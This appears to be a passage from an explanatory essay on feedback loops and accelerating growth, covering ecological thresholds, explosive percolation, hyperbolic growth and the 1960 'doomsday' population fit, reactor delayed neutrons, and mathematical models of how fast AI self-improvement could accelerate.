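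The signs can also give false alarms. If guests begin to come and go in larger groups, the variance rises although the loop gain hasn't changed. A more basic problem is that slow recovery indicates a loop gain close to 1, which doesn't always mean that a jump is near. At f = 3.6, the party has only one stable state at every level of music, so it can't jump. But at the midpoint of its curve, the loop gain is 0.9, a disturbance takes 22 minutes to shrink to a tenth, and the variance is about five times what it would be without feedback. These signs are much the same as those at x = −2.6 in the table. As the music improved further, the number of dancers would rise steeply but continuously, and it would retrace its path if the music got worse. The signs can identify a system that has become very sensitive, but they don't show whether or when it will jump.

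### Do ecosystems have thresholds?

Because a small change in conditions can cause a large change in a bistable system, governments would like to know where the tipping points are and avoid crossing them. Many environmental policies assume that such thresholds exist and that scientists can find them. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on 36 meta-analyses, studies that each pool the results of many experiments. Together they covered more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and added nutrients on natural communities. If thresholds were common, the effects should be small up to some level of pressure and much larger and more variable above it.

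In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the size of the effect changed with the pressure, so the experiments could detect a response. But Hillebrand and colleagues rarely found a threshold; in most cases the effects gradually became larger and more variable. They concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that managers can use, and that nobody is likely to be able to calculate a "safe" level of pressure. Hillebrand warned in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook a series of small losses, and may come to regard a damaged ecosystem as healthy over time.

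The data are stronger evidence that thresholds can't be located than that they don't exist. Hillebrand and colleagues also put thresholds into simulated data, and quite small random differences in the responses were enough to hide them. Differences between the frog eggs hid their thresholds in a similar way. Each egg was a switch, but the eggs switched at different doses, so their average rose smoothly. A meta-analysis likewise combines many lakes, meadows or reefs, each of which could have its own tipping point. Ecologists who defended the use of thresholds replied in 2021 that the evidence for them in particular ecosystems remained valid. Shallow lakes are the best-known example. Underwater plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow, so a lake that has turned murky can stay murky after pollution falls below the level that caused the change.

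A smooth average across many individuals doesn't prove that each one switches abruptly, either. Ferrell and Machleder settled the question for eggs by measuring 190 of them individually. Few ecologists can run the equivalent experiment, which would mean slowly pushing many separate lakes past the suspected threshold and back. Without such evidence, a policy based on a particular tipping point needs more justification than the general idea that nature is full of tipping points.

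### A jump that turned out to be continuous

Researchers can also mistake a very steep curve for a jump, even in a purely mathematical system with perfect data. One such system starts with a large number of separate points and joins pairs of them at random, one link at a time. All the clusters are small until there are more than half as many links as points, when one giant cluster begins to form. It grows by positive feedback, since a larger cluster is more likely to contain an end of the next link. But its share of the points rises continuously from near zero and reaches half when there are about 0.69 links per point.

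In 2009, Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer changed the procedure slightly. At each step they drew two possible links at random, multiplied the sizes of the two clusters that each would join, and kept the link with the smaller product. This rule slows the growth of the largest clusters, so the giant cluster forms later, at about 0.89 links per point. By then there are many medium-sized clusters, and a few more links join them. In simulations with millions of points, the largest cluster grew from a tiny share of the network to more than half of it, and the number of added links this took, as a share of the network's size, fell as the network grew. Achlioptas and colleagues concluded that the change was discontinuous, and it became known as "explosive percolation".

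Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke proved in 2011 that this change is continuous, as it is under any rule that chooses among a fixed number of random candidates. Roughly, a true jump would require many medium-sized clusters that together held a fixed share of all the points while remaining separate. But in a fixed proportion of draws, every candidate link would have both ends in these clusters, and the rule would have to join some of them whichever link it chose. They would therefore begin to merge into a giant cluster before the supposed jump.

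The curve is still very steep. For a closely related rule, physicists estimated in 2010 that the giant cluster's share grows roughly as the eighteenth root of the distance past the threshold. At one billionth of a link per point past the threshold, the cluster would already contain about a third of all the points. In a network of a million points, each added link is a step a thousand times larger than that, so no simulation of that size could have shown the smooth part of the curve.

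## Growth that speeds up as it proceeds

At the party, the floor filled only after the music improved, and the random network formed a giant cluster only once its links were dense enough. Some growth curves turn almost vertical without any threshold or change in conditions. This happens when the percentage growth rate rises with the size of whatever is growing.

One equation covers slowing, steady and accelerating growth:

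dA/dt = kA^p.

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the quantity, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p = 1, this rate is k at every size, so growth is exponential. The rate falls as A grows if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. Each time A doubles, the rate doubles if p = 2 and rises by 41% if p = 1.5.

### Solving the equation

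When p isn't 1, the trick is to follow A^(1−p) instead of A. By the chain rule it changes at the rate (1 − p)A^(−p) × dA/dt. Replacing dA/dt with kA^p cancels the powers of A and leaves (1 − p)k, a constant. So A^(1−p) moves in a straight line:

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt.

For p below 1, the line rises forever, and A grows as a power of time. At p = 0, A grows linearly. At p = ½, the square root of A grows linearly, so A eventually grows like t².

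For p above 1, A^(1−p) is 1 divided by a positive power of A, and the line slopes downward. It reaches zero at a definite date, when A would have to be infinite. If g is the percentage growth rate at the start, that date is

t* = 1/((p − 1)g),

and the curve on the way there is A(t) = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)). This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity.

Suppose A starts out growing at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The table shows how many years A takes to reach various multiples of its starting size.

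| Growth exponent (p) | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 43 | 180 | 612 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 23 | 46 | 69 | never |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 13.7 | 18 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 10 |

At p = 2, A only doubles in the first five of the ten years, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A takes nine years to grow tenfold, and all further growth happens in the tenth year. Growth speeds up this way even though k and p stay the same. The percentage growth rate is 1/((p − 1) × the time left), so at p = 2 it is 10% a year with ten years to go, 20% with five and 100% with one.

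The point where the explosion seems to begin on a graph of this curve depends on the range of the vertical axis. If the axis stops at 10 times the starting size, the curve seems to turn upward in about the seventh year. If it stops at 1,000 times, the curve is still in the bottom tenth of the graph five weeks before the end. If someone in year five relabelled the current size as 1 and counted time in units half as long, their curve from then on would be identical to the one drawn from the start.

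The date of the singularity is very sensitive to p when p is close to 1. At p = 1.1, with the same 10% starting growth rate, the singularity is 100 years away instead of 10. The first tenfold rise takes 20.6 years, compared with 23 for an exponential, and the growth rate rises only from 10% to 12.6% in that time. With ordinary measurement errors, few observers could rule out an exponential.

### When does the curve reach infinity?

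Growth doesn't have to follow a power of A. If dA/dt = f(A) for some other function f, the time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting size to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at that date. Otherwise, A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows. The function f must also stay above zero as A rises, or growth would stop.

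When a quantity grows hyperbolically, the times it takes to double add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many doublings. The total is infinite for exponential growth because every doubling takes the same amount of time.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws attention to growth that falls between these cases, such as dA/dt = A log A, with a natural logarithm. Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, but each doubling of A adds about 0.69 to it rather than multiplying it. If A starts near 1, the hundredth doubling takes very roughly a hundredth as long as the first. Doubling times therefore shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a series with no finite sum, so the growth is superexponential but has no singularity. Writing L for log A turns the equation into dL/dt = L, so L grows exponentially and A(t) = A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential.

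To compare this with the table, let A start at 10, again growing at 10% a year, which requires dA/dt = 0.0434 × A log A. Log A then doubles every 16 years, so A squares itself every 16 years. It reaches 100 after 16 years, 10,000 after 32 and 100 million after 48. By then, an exponential with the same start would have reached about 1,200, and the hyperbola with p = 1.1 about 6,800. Of these curves, only the hyperbola becomes infinite, at year 100, and it overtakes the A log A curve only in the last minute and a half before then. How fast a curve is rising now may matter much more to people living through the growth than whether it has a singularity.

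The zone between exponential growth and singular growth is narrow if f can be any smooth function. Replacing log A with its square makes the times for successive doublings shrink like 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on. These times have a finite sum, so A again becomes infinite in a finite time. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a plausible way for growth to fall within the zone. If A is the number of researchers, and each one's output grows as the logarithm of their number of colleagues, total output grows as A log A.

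### Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%

Suppose something's growth rate is 10% a month at first, 20% a month later, and 30% a month after that. This growth is faster than exponential. Among the curves dA/dt = kA^p, every one that grows faster than exponentially has a singularity, so someone who considered only these curves would expect one here too.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses these numbers to show why the conclusion doesn't follow. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows about 1,300-fold in one year and about 3 trillion-fold in two, but it never becomes infinite.

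In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the growth rate is 1/((p − 1) × the time left), so its reciprocal falls in a straight line to zero. Rates of 10%, 15% and 30% fit this pattern, because their reciprocals are 10, 6.7 and 3.3, and the next would be zero. Rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% don't, because their reciprocals are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5, which level off. Plotting the reciprocal is therefore a better check than seeing whether the growth rate has risen. But three noisy readings could fit either pattern, and even perfect readings describe f only over the sizes A has already passed through, while the integral depends on f at every size from there to infinity. A quantity could follow p = 2 until it had grown a millionfold and p = 1 from then on, or the reverse. A fixed delay somewhere in the feedback loop would also rule out a singularity.

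### How hard is each further improvement?

The equations so far take f as given. For a machine that improves itself, f depends on how much each piece of research adds and on whether later pieces add less. The computer scientist Aaron Roth separated these two factors with a toy model in which R is the amount of research done so far and I is the machine's intelligence. Research proceeds at a speed proportional to intelligence, so dR/dt = I, and intelligence depends on accumulated research as I = R^α. If α is 1, every unit of research adds equally to intelligence, and if α is below 1, later units add less.

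Substituting one equation into the other gives dI/dt = αI^(2−1/α), so the growth exponent is p = 2 − 1/α.

| Intelligence from research R | Growth exponent (p) | Intelligence over time |
|---|---|---|
| R^½ | 0 | t/2 |
| R^⅔ | 0.5 | (t/3)² |
| R^0.9 | 0.89 | (t/10)⁹ |
| R | 1 | exponential |
| R² | 1.5 | infinite at a finite date |

In the first three rows, a feedback loop is running and the machine keeps getting better at research, but its intelligence never grows exponentially. If intelligence is the logarithm of R, it grows even more slowly. It is still below 17 after a million steps, and would take about 370 billion steps to reach 30. Roth concluded that even an exponential explosion requires research on intelligence to have no diminishing returns at all, which he thought unlikely and contrary to experience.

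The algebra is right, but the definition of "no diminishing returns" is a weak point. In the α = 1 row, each breakthrough adds a fixed number of points, so a breakthrough that adds 10 points improves a 100-point machine by 10% but a 1,000-point machine by only 1%. Many technical improvements give the same percentage gain at any level. A trick that makes a slow program run 10% faster, for example, usually makes a fast program 10% faster too. If every unit of research raises intelligence by 10%, then dI/dt = 0.095I², the growth exponent is 2, and Roth's loop has a singularity. Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve is the same case, since each doubling of speed takes a constant amount of work.

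Percentage gains can shrink somewhat and still leave p above 1. If a doubling of intelligence cuts the gain from a unit of research from 10% to about 7%, p is 1.5. If it cuts the gain to 5%, p is exactly 1, and any steeper decline gives growth slower than exponential. So even if ideas get harder to find, p could be above or below 1. The history of computer chips gives some support for a p above 1, because for decades chip performance grew exponentially while the research effort behind it grew exponentially but much more slowly, which in Roth's terms means an α above 1. However, the exponent for AI research has to come from data on AI research.

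### A singularity with a date

World population is the most famous test of hyperbolic growth on real data. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) proposed that the percentage growth rate of a human population might rise with its size, because people can communicate and cooperate, and a larger population might therefore be better at overcoming the hazards around it. Biologists generally assume the opposite for animals, that crowding lowers the growth rate, and logistic curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

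They let the growth rate rise as N^(1/k), where N is the population, which makes the growth exponent 1 + 1/k. Then they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the best fit at k = 0.990, or p ≈ 2.01:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The typical deviation from the curve was about 7%. The date in the formula, 2026.87, is Friday, 13 November 2026.

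The fit appeared stable as well as close. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available at the time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own estimate a margin of 5.5 years, but this assumed that growth would keep following the formula. The chance that it would not was by far the larger uncertainty. Running the curve backwards should have raised some doubt, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

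According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster didn't believe that the human population would become infinite in 66 years and meant the equation as an illustration. The paper's subtitle also makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers nevertheless wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd".

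For three decades the curve stayed close to the actual population, so critics had little evidence against it. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) puts the actual population at 3 billion in 1960 and more than 5 billion by 1987. By 2020 the curve had reached 26.6 billion, more than three times the real figure. When the predicted doomsday came, there were about 8.3 billion people.

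SciTechDaily says the real population fell behind the curve around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. This small difference matters little. The curve was then rising by about 3% a year and the population by about 1.5%, so revising the population estimate by 1% moves the crossing by about eight months.

The growth rate fell below the curve long before the population did. The curve implied growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth was already about 2% in the 1960s, but it then declined and was below the curve by the late 1970s. The lead that population had built up took almost twenty more years to disappear, so the forecast would have looked successful throughout that time to anyone comparing only totals.

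### Why the loop stopped

In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster got the analysis right just when it stopped being valid. The demographer Dean Spears explains there that the formula rested on a mistaken explanation of the boom. Falling deaths, above all among children, had contributed more to it than births, and death rates can't keep falling at the same pace forever. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and a curve fitted to the total population doesn't show which of the two is changing.

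Birth rates then fell as well. The global rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, SciTechDaily reports. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a cut of about that size to avert their doomsday, but they thought society would need a deliberate control mechanism to achieve it. Instead, as Pielke describes, families chose to have fewer children as incomes, schooling and cities grew. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* (2026).

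The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller account of the loop in 1993. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he looked at population and economic growth over the last million years, found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population, and built equations that produce hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity.

Everyone can use a good idea once someone has had it, so twice as many people should improve technology about twice as fast in percentage terms. For most of history, better technology mainly fed more people and left the average person about as poor as before, so population rose in step with technology. If technology is A and population is proportional to A, then the percentage growth rate of A is also proportional to A, which means p = 2. This is very close to von Foerster's fitted value, though the derivation doesn't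 use his data.

Kremer also tested his theory by comparing isolated regions, instead of fitting a curve to world totals. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated several populations, including those of Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Larger regions could support more people, who would produce more ideas if Kremer was right. By about 1500, just before regular contact resumed, the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology. The theory predicts this pattern, but with so few regions it is hard to rule out other causes, such as differences in the plants and animals available for farming.

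Kremer's loop depends on better technology leading to more people, and that link broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes how population and technology fed each other until population growth slowed in the 1960s, and suggests that AI might restore the loop if money can buy researchers directly. On this view, the hyperbola was a fair description of a real process, and it failed because one of its conditions no longer held.

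### Adding chance to the curve

A plague that kills a third of the population leaves fewer people to have children, so every later population figure is lower too. Von Foerster's fit doesn't account for such lasting effects, because it treats each historical estimate as a point on a fixed curve plus an independent error. In 2020 the researcher David Roodman fitted a model to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model puts the randomness into growth itself, so the effects of good and bad luck carry forward, and it produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Growth in the model was still faster than exponential, and the median date for a singularity was 2047.

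Roodman's model also gives a measure of how surprising each period of history was, given what came before. World output grew faster than the model's middle path during the industrial era and more slowly in recent decades. Both departures lasted a long time, which is hard to explain with a model in which luck changes from moment to moment. They suggest that something besides chance and the size of the economy was affecting growth.

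Randomness makes the date uncertain even when the law of growth is exactly right. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model AI that improves AI, with improvements arriving one at a time at random moments. A singularity is still certain in their model when p is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date varies by an amount that depends on the size of the improvements. At p = 2, their formulas give a standard deviation of 22% of the expected wait if each improvement raises A by 10%, and 58% if each doubles A. These percentages stay the same as the date approaches. With 10% improvements, the standard deviation is therefore about two years when the expected wait is ten years, and about eleven weeks when it is one year. These figures assume that the observer knows p and the present rate of improvement, which nobody does for world output.

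### How good is the ancient evidence?

Historians estimate the world's population in the year 1 from Roman and Han Chinese censuses and, for most other places, from the area of farmland, the size of towns and a good deal of judgement. Their estimates run from about 170 million to 400 million. The 1960 formula gives 95 million, well below that range. For the year 1000 it gives 187 million, against estimates of roughly 250 to 345 million. The formula has population nearly doubling in those thousand years, while some historical series show a rise of about half and others show none. The 7% deviation therefore applies to the 24 estimates that von Foerster and colleagues used, and the formula fits later reconstructions much worse.

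Figures for ancient output are no better. Economists often assume that the average person lived close to subsistence, then multiply a near-constant income by the estimated population. A long series of world output therefore repeats much of the population series and provides little independent evidence for the same curve. Where scholars have filled gaps by assuming smooth growth between two better-known dates, that assumption also produces some of the smoothness in the data.

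Other formulas also fit the population data. IFLScience's *Seen Reports That The Global Population Is Set To Halve By 2064* describes one from the physicist Alessio Zaccone, in which population grows as exp[(t/τ)^b], with τ and b set separately for each historical period. When b is above 1, growth is superexponential but has no singularity. Setting b = 2 gives the curve with growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A formula whose values are reset for each period can fit almost any history, so the good fit is little evidence that this one is right. But it shows that the hyperbola isn't the only curve that fits the data.

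The most serious rival to the hyperbolic account is a series of exponentials. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson fitted the history of world output with three modes of growth, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry. Each has a roughly constant growth rate, much higher than the last. On a graph covering many thousands of years, a few such steps are hard to distinguish from a continuous hyperbola. If growth is hyperbolic, size drives acceleration, so growth should speed up whenever population and technology increase together. In a series of exponentials, growth speeds up only when something like agriculture or the steam engine comes along, and the size of the economy is little help in predicting when that will next happen.

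In both accounts, growth was far faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth, so the expectation that growth rates will never change conflicts with most of history. To choose between them, researchers would need to know whether growth sped up steadily in the centuries before 1700 or stayed about the same, but the error in the estimates for that period is often larger than the growth itself.

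## How the time around the loop limits acceleration

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any gain in A immediately starts to produce further gains, but real loops take time. Children take years to become parents, and a company has to design, train and test a better AI model before that model can help build the next one. The time it takes to go around the loop once is called the generation time, and it limits how sharply growth can accelerate. Nuclear reactors are a good first example because physicists have measured both the loop's gain and its generation time.

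### Why the first reactor was slow

A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases two or three more, and some of these split other nuclei. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. It is the reaction's loop gain, so the reaction grows when k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago, on 2 December 1942. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) put k at about 1.0006 with all the control strips out, and found that the intensity of the reaction doubled about once a minute.

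That is surprisingly slow. At 0.06% growth per generation, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. A neutron in graphite takes roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission, so the doubling should have taken little more than a second.

The difference comes from a few late neutrons. More than 99% are "prompt", meaning they leave almost at the instant the nucleus splits. The rest are "delayed" neutrons, which fragments of the split nucleus can release seconds or minutes later. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a page from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives the delayed share as 0.65% for uranium-235 and the fragments' half-lives as 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. On these figures, a delayed neutron arrives about 13 seconds late on average. The average generation time for all neutrons is then about 0.085 seconds, and the delayed 0.65% account for nearly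 all of it.

At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a loop gain of only 0.994. Without the delayed neutrons, a chain started by one neutron would produce about 170 neutrons in total and then stop. The reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive, so people had time to control it by hand. They pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the reaction to reach the intensity they wanted, and pushed the strip back to about the balance point. After that, they moved it a centimetre or two occasionally as the air pressure changed.

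This protection ends at k ≈ 1.0065, where the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. At k = 1.01, the loop gain from prompt neutrons alone is about 1.003, and the intensity of a graphite pile would double in about a fifth of a second. An increase of less than 1% in k would make growth several hundred times faster, because growth would no longer depend on the delayed neutrons.

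Physicists knew about the delay before they built the pile. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, describes an experiment reported in May 1942. The physicists bombarded uranium with neutrons from an accelerator, switched the accelerator off, and counted the neutrons that kept coming for up to 13 minutes. They found that about 1% of all the neutrons from fission were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second, somewhat more than the modern figure.

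### Growth in separate rounds

A chain reaction involves so many neutrons that its growth looks smooth. AI models are few, and a new one arrives all at once, so it is more natural to describe their improvement in rounds. If A is capability and f(A) is what one round adds, then

A after the round = A + f(A).

Suppose each round adds f(A) = A² to A, starting from A = 1 with one round per unit of time. The successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. The solution to the matching differential equation, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite at t = 1, when the round-by-round version has only reached 2. Shorter rounds, each adding proportionally less, bring the two closer together.

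| Length of a round | A at t = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | about 30 |
| no delay | infinite |

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this observation into a theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and Aₙ the capability after it. Capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and Aₙ eventually passes every finite level. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If Aₙ stays below some bound, more rounds can't raise it past that bound. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

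A minimum generation time rules out a singularity, however large the steps. If each round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a loop with any fixed delay.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two processes. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, and round n takes 1/n units of time. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within about 2.1 units of time. But 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum, so there is no singularity. In the second, round n adds only 1/n but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. That small change in timing is enough to produce a singularity at about t = 100.6. At t = 26, however, the second process has gained only about 30, and it is far behind the first for most of the time before its singularity.

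The theorem depends on the generation time, and the doubling time is a poor substitute for it. Suppose each round in the A² example takes a month. In the fifth round, A grows 1,807-fold, which is equivalent to doubling every 2.8 days. The generation time is still a month, but someone who tracked only the doubling time might expect a singularity, because the doubling time is heading for zero.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

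A decade before Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve, Solomonoff (1985) described a similar process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that computing power per dollar was doubling every four years. Once artificial computer scientists matched the capacity of all human computer scientists combined, there would be twice as much research, and the doubling time would fall to two years.

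In Solomonoff's equations, c is the size of the research community, counting the human part as 1, and x is computing power per dollar:

dc/dt = sx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c.

In Solomonoff's model, money buys artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper. The rate of spending is s, and s = 1 would buy the equivalent of the human research community in a year at the starting price. The equations reach infinity after about 4½ years if s = 1, 11 years if s = 0.1 and 21½ years if s = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and noted that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor. He thought a hundredfold gain in the 11 years was very likely.

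Ord retells the example with Yudkowsky's doubling times (2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on), which put the singularity at the end of year four. But new chips take time to design and manufacture. The table shows what happens if doubling times shrink in the same way until they reach a minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 32 |
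| 3 months | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | 1.1 billion |
| 1 day | 2,048 | about 10^113 | about 10^223 |
| no minimum | infinite | | |

In every row with a minimum, growth becomes exponential, so none has a singularity. The result for one day is still absurd, since 10^113 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so some other limit would have to stop the growth.

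The total wait can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that if generation n of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, ½, 2/9, ⅛ and so on, in years, and the whole series adds up to about 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, the waits are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on, and the total is infinite.

### From human speed to machine speed

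Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches what would happen instead if each round improved AI by the same percentage. At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and the curve levels off.

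Suppose each round improves AI by 10%, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. If rounds could keep getting shorter, infinitely many would fit into ten years, and the growth curve would become infinite at that point. Suppose instead that a round can't take less than about a month. Rounds reach that length after 24 rounds, or 9.2 years, when AI is about ten times as good as at the start. At the end of year ten it is 23 times as good, and from then on it improves about threefold a year, compared with 10% in the first year. A hyperbola would fit the first nine years almost perfectly but stop fitting within months after that.

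Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential only if each round brings the same percentage gain. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear. A loop can be dangerous even if it eventually stops accelerating. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-speed progress every year, without changing the shape of the curve.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

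Ord's theorem separates growth with a singularity from growth without one, but it doesn't give the rate at which a loop with a fixed delay will accelerate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models such a loop much as a physicist models a reactor. Capability, x, is measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage falls in the cost of a fixed set of tasks. The speed of progress is the product of the baseline research effort, the ease of further research, and a boost from the AI that existed a time τ earlier. The delay τ includes every step between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research.

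The central quantity is

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the feedback strength, the gain in research productivity that one unit of capability would bring if researchers could use all of it. χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and integration. σ is the hardening of research, the rate at which progress makes the next step more difficult. Suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3%, but labs lose half of that gain during testing, training and integration, leaving 1.5%. If the same improvement has used up easy ideas and made the remaining research 1% less productive, R is 1.5.

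To find the threshold, imagine that a lab has a small lead ξ over where it would otherwise have been. The lead changes as

dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vχaξ(t − τ),

where v is the current speed of progress. Harder research shrinks the lead, and feedback from the better AI enlarges it after the delay. A constant lead makes ξ(t) and ξ(t − τ) equal, so the terms cancel exactly when χa = σ, or R = 1. Neither v nor τ affects this. Without the delay, and with constant χa and σ, the model reduces to the familiar dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + χa − σ. R is then above 1 exactly when p is.

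The delay matters above the threshold. A lead that grows as e^(λt) has to satisfy λ + vσ = vχae^(−λτ). When v is very large, λ is negligible next to vσ, which leaves e^(λτ) = R. The growth rate of the lead is then

λ = ln(R)/τ.

In other words, the lead grows R-fold on each trip around the loop. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, solving the full equation gives these doubling times:

| How fast progress makes research harder (vσ, per year) | Years for a lead to double |
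|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| limit | 0.85 |

Each row describes research ten times as fast as the row above. Going from 0.1 to 1 saves more than twelve years, but going from 10 to 100 saves only two months. At those speeds, adding chips or researchers hardly helps, while halving the delay would halve the limiting doubling time.

Progress can therefore be fast without being self-amplifying. If a government doubles research spending, v rises, but R stays the same unless the money also changes the feedback, for example by making tests faster. A field with R = 0.5 could advance quickly for as long as the funding continued. Self-amplifying progress can also be slow. With R = 1.05 and vσ = 0.1, a lead takes about 146 years to double. The reaction in Fermi's pile was likewise certain to grow, but slowly enough to control by hand.

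Burtsev also simulated whole trajectories with a delay of half a year. Research gets harder without limit as x approaches 1, so R eventually falls back below 1 in every run. Burtsev places AGI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at x = 0.8.

| Feedback strength (a) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
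| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys and, since nobody has measured a, chose its values to show different kinds of behaviour. The pattern across the runs is more informative. Even when R never exceeds 0.18, feedback brings superintelligence 22 years closer. In the run with a = 3, R is above 1 only briefly, well before AGI, yet the wait for AGI falls by almost half.

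The last row shows how little a delay may slow progress. Superintelligence follows AGI by 0.45 years, less than the half year an improvement takes to go around the loop. It therefore arrives before AGI has had any effect on research, and feedback from earlier, weaker systems drives all the progress from AGI to superintelligence. A delay limits how many trips around the loop can happen in a given time, but not how much progress one trip can bring.

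Labs also learn from each other, so leads can grow across labs even if they would fade within each one. Suppose that a lead in either of two labs returns 0.7 of itself within that lab and adds 0.4 to the other. Each lab has an R of 0.7 on its own, but the two together have an R of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three labs that were each below the threshold but shared their advances went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three more secretive labs took 6.1 years, although they put in more research effort and had shorter delays. These numbers are illustrative too, but because labs can add to each other's leads, checking each company separately cannot establish that AI progress as a whole is below the threshold.

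### Which AI loops are fast?

Several loops could run at once, with very different generation times. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, distinguishes between improving AI software, designing better chips, and building more chip factories. The generation times in its estimates and Ord's examples range from seconds to decades.

| What AI improves | Time for one round |
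|---|---|
| The scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools around a model | seconds |
| An existing model, through fine-tuning and other post-training | days to months |
| A new model, trained from scratch | about 3 months |
| Chip designs and processes in existing factories | many months |
| The number of chip factories | years |
| The successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | decades |

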